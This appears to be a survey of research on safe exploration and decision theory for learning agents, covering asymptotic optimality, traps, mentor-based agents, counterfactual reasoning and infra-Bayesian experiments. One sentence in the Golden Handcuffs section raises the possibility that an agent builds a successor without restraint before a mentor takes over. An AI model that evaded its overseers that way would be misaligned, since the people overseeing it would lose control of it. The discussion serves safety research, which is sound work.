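An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value still attainable from its current situation shrinks to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time shrink to zero. The 2019 paper *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes Inq, an agent that meets the strong standard if its horizon is bounded. Inq explores more often the more it expects to learn.

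Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such a guarantee is dangerous. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects never come arbitrarily close to the maximum reward forever. The argument for the strong version runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the agent tries something *n* times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
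2. Some computable environment is exactly like the true one so far, but will pay the maximum reward forever if the agent tries the thing once more.
3. The agent never does, so it sees and does the same in both environments.
4. In the second environment, it is therefore always one attempt away from heaven while earning clearly less. This means that it isn't asymptotically optimal there.
5. So an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must keep trying everything. If each attempt at something has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

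So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no more recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to run out of such opportunities. A chess program that could never harm itself meets this condition without losing any power, so the theorem matters only where destruction remains possible. A similar result holds for the weak version if the opportunities recur often enough.

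The guarantee is also weaker than it seems. An agent in a trap counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Simple random exploration doesn't even secure this guarantee. Suppose an opportunity appears only in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent explores in round t with probability 1/t. The expected number of times it explores at an opportunity is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it may easily miss them all.

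Against this background, a Bayesian agent that stops exploring looks sensible. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one act always yields a reward of 0.5, while another yields 0 until some unknown round and 1 in every round after that. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this round never comes, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second act once raises the expected value per round from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the act still yields 0 in round 100, trying it again would have an expected value of at most 0.455 per round, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying it. The agent will then miss the higher reward if the second act starts yielding 1 in round 1,000. One of these researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but never tested it, although he realized that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

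### Assuming away traps, or asking for help

No learning method can avoid traps without a further assumption. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple proof. An agent has two acts. One gives a reward of 1 every round, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two cases.

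Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Another approach compares the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this standard can count an agent as successful even when it is stuck in a terrible state. The first two assumptions are reasonable for a game or a simulator, but not for a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

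Kosoy instead lets the agent hand some of its choices to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking the best act, but it needn't be good otherwise. In a bandit problem, which has no traps, an adviser that pulls levers at random is good enough. The agent picks its policies by a form of Thompson sampling. Before each act, it checks whether every hypothesis it still takes seriously implies that the adviser might take that act. If so, the act is safe and the agent takes it. If not, the agent lets the adviser act and watches what it does.

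In the example with the unknown act, an agent that delegates will eventually see the adviser take that act if it is the best one. The agent then learns that the act isn't a trap and what reward it gives. Kosoy proves that if the agent looks about H rounds ahead, its regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most as H^(1/4). Looking 10,000 times further ahead therefore raises the bound on regret 1,000-fold, but the bound on delegations only tenfold.

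The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and acts, and the designer has to fix the horizon in advance. It also assumes that the adviser bases choices on a state the agent can see. An adviser who acted on private information could mislead the agent, as the hockey player's record misled the coach who couldn't see the player's health.

Plaut and colleagues remove the restriction to finitely many states, which matters because an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same situation twice. Their agent measures how similar each situation is to earlier ones and asks a mentor for help when it is unfamiliar. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is measured against the mentor, so an agent with a mediocre mentor is only guaranteed mediocre performance. The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations take more numbers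 to describe. With *n* numbers, the bound on regret over T rounds grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten numbers, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many rounds.

### Settling for the mentor's standard

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which operates in environments as general as AIXI's and leaves all exploration to a mentor. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. If its horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's true policy, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, using a mentor who knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal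 agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Mentee can still fall into a trap when it isn't exploring, because it may misjudge a situation it has never met. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address this by changing the prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent thinks that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, which forces the agent to explore, but only policies that someone already trusts. The probability of a random takeover declines as t^(−1/3), reaching 1% by round 1,000,000.

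Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent is competitive with its best mentor on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T rounds. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause a given kind of event, such as a particular catastrophe. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event. The fear of hell cripples AIXI in Leike and Hutter's theorem, but it is useful here because the mentors can show the agent that some departures are harmless.

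The agent is safer because it treats good and bad novelties alike, but this means it may never achieve anything that its mentors couldn't. The agent also isn't computable, so any practical version would have to approximate it. The guarantee fails if a mentor causes the catastrophe. A mentor who takes control may also be too late if the agent has already built a successor without the same restraint.

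## Decision procedures meant to do without forced exploration

An agent that explores only when it expects to benefit may never try some acts, but it still needs sensible beliefs about them. Demski, Jessica Taylor and Kosoy have each worked on agents that might form such beliefs without random trials. Their proposals draw these beliefs from different sources, and most are unfinished.

### Counterfactual beliefs with few rules

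In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares counterfactuals with probabilities. The laws of probability don't determine how likely rain is. They only exclude incoherent combinations, such as giving 70% both to rain and to no rain. Demski thinks the search for one correct way of imagining untaken acts has led people astray. A theory should allow many different counterfactual beliefs and identify the few rules they must obey. His proposal has five parts:

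1. The agent has beliefs of the form C(A | B), "if B were so, A would be so", which it doesn't calculate from its other beliefs.
2. If C(A | B) is true and B is true, then A is true. Taking an act therefore tests what the agent believed about it.
3. The agent takes the act with the highest counterfactual expectation, counting the value of what it would learn. It has no chicken rule and runs no random trials.
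4. Further rules make the counterfactual and conditional expectations of each act converge with experience, since a bookie could exploit a lasting gap.
5. These rules must not let a proof about an act fix its counterfactual expectation. The two expectations can then differ in hypothetical situations that never arise.

Permissive CDT consists of the first three parts, and any extra rules must be weak enough to let an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Restrictive CDT, which Demski prefers, includes all five parts.

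The Troll Bridge argument infers that an agent will refuse to cross if it proves that crossing brings −10. Both versions of CDT block this inference, because such a proof needn't lower the counterfactual expectation of crossing. Permissive CDT lets the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations disagree forever, while restrictive CDT requires them to agree in the long run, which is possible in Troll Bridge.

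The rule in part 2 may already cause trouble here. If the agent has proved that crossing brings −10, then "the agent crosses" and "crossing would bring 10" can't both be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. An agent 90% sure that it will cross can therefore give at most 10% to "crossing would bring 10", which makes crossing look bad. Demski lists as unsolved the question of which rules are compatible with crossing.

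A commenter raised a more general worry that if the agent's counterfactual reasoning works much like arithmetic, a troll could blow up the bridge whenever *that* reasoning is inconsistent, and the original argument would apply again. Demski agreed that the concern is serious. He wants to keep the rules for counterfactuals very weak, and he admits that the wrong starting beliefs could still lead the agent to refuse to cross.

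### What the agent fails to learn from $10

Demski rejects permissive CDT partly because of how it learns in a repeated Newcomb's problem. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, whose traders bet on how much each act would earn. Most of the money belongs to traders who accept a causal hypothesis, which treats the contents of the big box as fixed. If p is the probability that the agent takes only the big box, these traders expect 10p from taking it alone and 10p + 1 from taking both. Traders who accept a logical hypothesis let the contents vary with the choice, so they always expect 10 from taking only the big box and 1 from taking both.

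| Probability of taking one box | Causal: one box | Causal: both | Logical: one box | Logical: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The logical hypothesis is always right about the act the agent takes. But when the agent is sure what it will do, the causal hypothesis makes the same prediction about that act, so the round gives no evidence for one over the other. Only a round in which the agent is unsure appears to test them against each other.

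Suppose the probability is 0.5, and the agent takes one box and receives 10. The rule in part 2 then requires the market to value one box at 10. The causal traders conclude that the big box was full, so they raise their estimate for both boxes from 6 to 11. The agent didn't take both boxes, so it never gets evidence against the new estimate.

The logical traders may not profit from being right. Suppose a trader bought a contract on the reward from one box at 5 and sold a contract on the reward from both boxes at 6. The trader gains 5 when the one-box contract rises to 10, but loses 5 when the two-box contract rises to 11. If the agent had taken both boxes and received 1, the prices would have fallen to 0 and 1, and the trader would again have broken even. Demski couldn't find a way for the traders to profit, but left open whether one exists. A commenter thought they would profit if the price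 for the untaken act stayed constant. Whether they profit therefore depends on how the market prices the contract for the untaken act, which no payout settles.

Eisenstat once defended the causal traders' conclusion. An agent that takes one box only as an experiment might suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent took one box for the money. No experiment could refute this suspicion. Demski objects that an agent should be able to learn the values of a $5 and a $10 bill by trying each, and that a learning rule that protects the causal hypothesis so well could prevent this.

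### Refundable bets

One repair is to refund every bet on an act that the agent doesn't take. In the round above, the logical trader would then keep the 5 it gained on the one-box contract and lose nothing on the two-box contract. If the agent had taken both boxes, the trader would have gained 5 on the two-box contract, which it sold at 6, and the market would have refunded the one-box contract. Either way, the logical traders get richer in uncertain rounds. With enough such rounds, they come to control the prices, and the agent learns to take one box.

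Ordinary conditional bets already include a refund, but they would bring back the problem at the bridge. A bet on "I get 10, given that I cross" combines a bet on "I cross and get 10" with another that returns the stake if the agent doesn't cross. Once the agent has proved that crossing brings −10, the bet on "I cross and get 10" is worthless, and the probability of getting 10 given crossing drops to zero. Demski wants a single contract that traders can't split into separate bets. A trader who used the proof to bet on an explosion would then profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. Demski admits that this "sounds like a huge hack".

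The idea also departs further from probability theory than Popper functions do, because the price of Demski's contract could differ from the ratio P(A and B) / P(B) even when P(B) is positive.

If the agent is certain not to take an act, the market will refund every bet on it, so traders can offer any price without risk and the price is uninformative. Demski therefore thinks this version probably still needs the chicken rule, though he hopes otherwise. He doesn't expect the rule to stop the agent from crossing. The Troll Bridge argument has to show that the agent crossed because of the chicken rule, which means ruling out that crossing had the higher expected value. It can't rule that out here, because a refundable contract can keep a high price despite the proof.

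Demski has no theorem about what either version would learn. To prove one, he expects to have to assume that the environment has no traps and that the agent gets good feedback about its rewards. For permissive CDT, he would also assume that the problem isn't Newcomb-like. He argues that if such an agent cares enough about the future, it will keep testing any act on which its two expectations disagree, because settling the disagreement is valuable. He also suggests using human feedback. An agent alone never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently, but a person could correct the estimates that look most wrong.

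### Conditional probabilities as limits

In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor keeps EDT and repairs its conditional probabilities. Taylor observes that the wrong answer to the five-and-ten problem is extremely unstable. An agent certain of taking the $5 can believe anything about what would happen if it took the $10. But if it gives taking the $10 any positive probability ε, the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is ε/ε = 1. The ratio stays at 1 as ε shrinks, so we can use 1 as the conditional probability even when ε is zero.

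This is harder to apply to an agent whose act depends on its probabilities, which depend in turn on its act. Taylor uses a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that reports which of two conditional probabilities is greater. The programs it is asked about may themselves consult the oracle. The construction, with some technical details left out, is as follows.

1. Take a probability distribution over oracles that gives every possible oracle a positive probability. Any act that the agent would take under some oracle then has positive probability too.
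2. Find a distribution over oracles that answers questions about the original distribution correctly.
3. Repeat this for a sequence of original distributions, and see which pairs of distributions the sequence approaches. The original distributions in the limit may give some oracles, and so some acts, probability zero.
4. Look for a distribution that the process pairs with itself. Its oracles answer correctly about a world in which the agent relies on their answers.

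Taylor proves that such a distribution exists for any finite set of programs that meets her conditions. In her version of the five-and-ten problem, the better act yields 1 and the worse act yields 0. At every step before the limit, winning has probability 1 given the better act and 0 given the worse, so a correct oracle favors the better act. This also holds in the limit, so the agent takes the better act with probability 1. It never has to run a trial, because the small probabilities appear only in the definition. Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory, which requires each player's strategy to remain a good choice when players have a tiny chance of making a mistake.

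In a comment under *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor reports a flaw in her method for handling three acts, which splits the agent into sub-agents that each choose between two options. Suppose an early sub-agent can take 0 or pass control to a late one, which chooses between 0.5 and 1. The late sub-agent may settle on 0.5. Suppose that, before the limit, it chooses 1 with probability ε, and the early sub-agent takes 0 in 90% of those cases. Choosing 1 then has a conditional expectation of only 0.1, however small ε is. In the limit the early sub-agent never takes 0, but the conditional expectation of choosing 1 is still 0.1, so the late sub-agent stays with 0.5.

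The cosmic-ray example had the same difficulty, because the circumstances that happened to accompany a rare act determined its conditional expectation. Taking a limit gives the expectation a definite value, but not necessarily the right one. Taylor thinks an oracle that can give more than two answers would fix the three-act case, but she calls the flaw serious for sequences of decisions and for groups of agents that share a payoff. She also leaves open whether a version of Troll Bridge defeats her agent.

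### If the act were different, so would the code be

Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* tries to avoid counterfactuals in which a program returns something other than what it actually returns. Suppose a robot has read its own code, A, and takes act X. Later it wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Code A returns X, so a world in which the robot runs A and takes Y is contradictory.

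One alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot is unsure what it will do, and it can choose by working out what follows logically from each act. But someone who knows more about the robot may judge its options differently, which makes it hard for one agent to assess another's choice. The robot may also become certain of its act too early and be misled by a spurious proof. Taylor thinks it would probably need a chicken rule to prevent this, which would expose it to the troll.

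Taylor prefers the other alternative, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, B, and would have read B instead of A. A proof that A returns X therefore doesn't prevent the robot from considering Y, and Taylor concludes that the robot doesn't need a chicken rule. But her approach requires the code that the robot reads to depend on what it does afterwards.

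Demski replies that worlds in which the robot has different code may be very unlike ours. Suppose the robot has always gone left and received 10, while going right would bring 5. A program that went right after always going left might exist only in a strange world, where the rewards could be strange too. If the robot thinks that going right brings 100 in a fifth of such worlds and 5 in the rest, it expects 24 from going right, which is more than 10, so it takes the worse path.

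Taylor answers that it would be even stranger for code that correctly maximizes reward to choose the worse path. She agrees that her proposal resembles the smoking lesion problem, because the act is evidence about what kind of agent the robot is. A commenter suggested using code identical to A except in the current situation, as in Pearl's method. This would keep the rewards normal, and Taylor accepted it as one way to complete the theory. But she had pointed out that a troll could punish code that has a special case added.

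### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't represent the whole world, including themselves, in any of their hypotheses. In his introduction to an interview with Kosoy, Filan (2021) describes it as a change to Bayesian decision theory meant to succeed in environments that can simulate the agent.

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses in a set without probabilities, and judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. If Ψ is the set and f gives the reward for each possible history, the value is

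min over Ψ of (λ × E_μ[f] + b)

where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is its weight and b is an offset. The offset stands for the reward the agent expected from histories it has since ruled out.

An example shows why the agent needs the offset. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent sees a signal. Without a signal, it gets 10 under hypothesis H₁ and 0 under H₂. With a signal, it chooses between a guaranteed 4 and a gamble that gives 0 under H₁ and 8 under H₂.

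| Plan if there is a signal | Value under H₁ | Value under H₂ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 4 |
| Take the sure 4 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 2 |

The agent should plan to gamble. But if it ignored the other half of the sums in the table after seeing the signal, the gamble's worst case would be 0 and the agent would take the sure 4 instead. An infra-Bayesian agent carries over an offset of 5 for H₁ and 0 for H₂, so it still prefers the gamble.

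According to *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, an infra-Bayesian agent acts in Newcomb's problem like an EDT agent that is certain the predictor makes no mistakes. The two agents differ in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for $100 if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives a large prize, but only to those who would have paid on tails. An EDT agent that sees tails refuses to pay, while the infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts the prize it might have won. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* extends the theory to repeated versions of these and related problems.

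### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian program on simple choices without lasting consequences. In their Newcomb's problem, with its prizes of 1 and 10, a program that takes one box with probability p against a predictor of accuracy α gets an average reward of

(20α − 11) × p + 11 − 10α

which rises with p only if α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes, the program chose correctly at every accuracy tested. It knew the whole set-up in advance, so planning for the worst case made no difference here. The program succeeded because it compared policies instead of single acts.

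In another test, one lever paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change these probabilities every round. The program always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would not have switched however well the first lever paid. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were sure of some other combination of extreme probabilities. But this comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues concede, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.

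In the last test, one lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of causing a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
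|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs, but it avoided the catastrophes that a Bayesian agent with inaccurate beliefs suffered. Thompson sampling hardly helped the misinformed agent, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

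In safe worlds, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to the agent's regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent learned which lever paid more, then avoided it because it might be dangerous, and so missed the evidence that it was safe. Caution can therefore keep an agent from correcting a false belief that an action is dangerous, just as bad luck or a spurious proof can. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows linearly.

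### Whether good learning makes the theory unnecessary

If an agent reliably learns to do well, it may not matter how it judges the actions it doesn't take. In the comments on Demski's post, Kosoy asked for a problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent fails because it doesn't treat proofs as conclusive. Demski didn't have one, because his question was about agents that do reason logically.

Kosoy also asked why beliefs should have to withstand bets that nobody can make. She thinks we should derive the standards for good beliefs from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski granted that this is a weakness of his approach but defended betting arguments because they lead to principles that are attractive for other reasons. He and Kosoy disagree less than this suggests, since he also thinks a convincing guarantee of good performance would resolve many decision puzzles at once.

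The existing guarantees are more limited. Kosoy's condition for learning is that there are no traps. In her simplest example, no episode affects the next, and a bandit algorithm called Exp3 chooses among hypotheses at random, favoring those that have worked before. This example therefore still relies on random trials, though of whole hypotheses. Kosoy said that practical algorithms with strong guarantees existed only for simple classes of environments, such as those with few states. She suggested studying Troll Bridge with a logical version of her theory, but didn't know what the result would be.

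### What exists so far

| Proposal | Five-and-ten | Newcomb's problem | Troll Bridge | Traps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive CDT | Can learn by trying both bills | May take both boxes forever | Meant to cross | Avoids acts it thinks too risky | Sketch |
| Restrictive CDT | Can learn by trying both bills | Meant to learn to take one box | Meant to cross | Same as permissive CDT | Sketch |
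| Conditional oracles | Takes the $10 (proved) | No result | Open | No result | Existence proof, with a known flaw |
| Policy-dependent code | Avoids the spurious proof, but may learn badly | No result | Depends on the alternative code | No result | Sketch |
| Infra-Bayesianism | No result | One box if accuracy exceeds 55% (tested) | No agreed version | Cautious, at a high price in safe worlds (tested) | Theory and a small program |

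Demski wrote in 2021 that he had considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" for about a year, apart from the mathematics. In reply to an enthusiastic comment, he said he should have put this more modestly. A reader later asked whether anyone had attempted the mathematics and whether Demski still found the approach promising, but got no answer. Another commenter outlined a theory under which the two kinds of expectation would agree and the agent would cross the bridge, but the theory had no account of learning, and whether the agent took one box depended on how the problem was set up.
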